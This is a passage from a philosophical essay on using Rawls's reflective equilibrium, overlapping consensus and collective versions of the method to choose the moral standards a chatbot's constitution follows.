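Rawls anticipated much of this. He accepted that one person might have no unique equilibrium and that the course of her reflection might affect which one she reaches. He set the issue aside, describing the method as "a kind of psychology" that does not presuppose objective moral truths. That answer is reasonable if the goal is to describe a person's sense of justice, but it is less satisfying for a user who has asked a chatbot what to do and would have received different advice if the developers had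 considered their cases in another order.

Believers in objective moral truth can also reply that the truth may stay fixed while people's equilibria change, and that a belief can become better justified without being certain. Developers could therefore run the process several times and treat a verdict as firm only if it appears in every result. Where the results differ, the system could explain the considerations on each side.

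### Whose equilibrium?

The simplest option is to aim for the designers' own equilibrium. Rawls and Daniels first described reflective equilibrium as a method for one philosopher working out her own views, and a small team writing a constitution does something similar. The team can produce a coherent document, and it is clear who is responsible for it. But Annette Baier was not satisfied with a theory that fitted all her own judgments if other people's judgments might require a different one. Chatbot users have more reason to complain than a philosopher's readers, because they may depend on the chatbot's decisions without seeing the arguments behind them.

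In his later work, Rawls looked for an *overlapping consensus*, in which people with different religious and philosophical outlooks accept the same political principles, each for their own reasons. He called an equilibrium "general" when everyone's considered judgments affirm the same conception of justice, and "full" when it is both general and wide. In the formal model, by contrast, a single agent can be in full equilibrium.

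A chatbot's users might reach an overlapping consensus that lying about a car's brakes is wrong, even if one believes that God forbids fraud and another cares only about the risk of a crash. They may still disagree about lies at birthday parties. Rawls wanted agreement on the basic structure of society, so he could leave many everyday questions open, but people often ask chatbots those questions. An overlapping consensus is therefore a better source for a few firm constraints than for a whole moral outlook. It may also fail to form. According to the project page *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, Richard Lohse has run simulations to identify conditions under which an overlapping consensus is possible or likely.

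Other philosophers begin with the public's views instead of one person's. In 2021, Julian Savulescu and colleagues proposed a version that draws on survey data and is sometimes called collective reflective equilibrium. In a study of social disadvantage, Jonathan Wolff and Avner de Shalit discussed their theory in interviews with disadvantaged people and those who provide services to them, then revised it in response. Surveys can reach far more people, but interviews let participants explain themselves and object to the researchers' questions.

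Alice Baderin doubts that the public can supply the theory as well as the judgments. Many people may have no general moral principles, and those who do may hold conflicting ones. She proposes that a theorist should use the public's judgments about particular cases but not their theories. These judgments are useful because they are independent of the theorist's principles, whereas a philosopher's own judgments about cases have usually been shaped by the theories she knows. The theorist may reject some of the public's judgments, but she is not seriously engaged in the method if she never adapts her theory to them.

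Baderin's proposal suits developers who need judgments that their constitution has not influenced. The adjustment is not really mutual, though, because the theorist can overrule the public's judgments but cannot revise them on the public's behalf. Developers could reduce this problem by collecting people's verdicts on cases, then showing them the principle that conflicts with those verdicts and asking whether they want to change anything. The first answers would test the principle independently, and the second would show whether people accept it on reflection. Developers should keep both sets, because the second is not independent of the principle.

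A company could also build separate models for different outlooks instead of choosing a single equilibrium. This would work best for advice that mainly affects the person asking, such as how to observe a religious custom. It would not work for a kidney exchange, where patients with different outlooks need a common policy. People who share an outlook would still disagree on some questions, so someone would have to decide whose views their model follows. A separate model could also protect a group's prejudices from outside criticism.

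Developers could combine these answers according to whom a decision affects. A chatbot could apply the sister's own standards when she asks whether to feel guilty about her white lie. When she asks it to write to her brother, it would need standards he could also accept.
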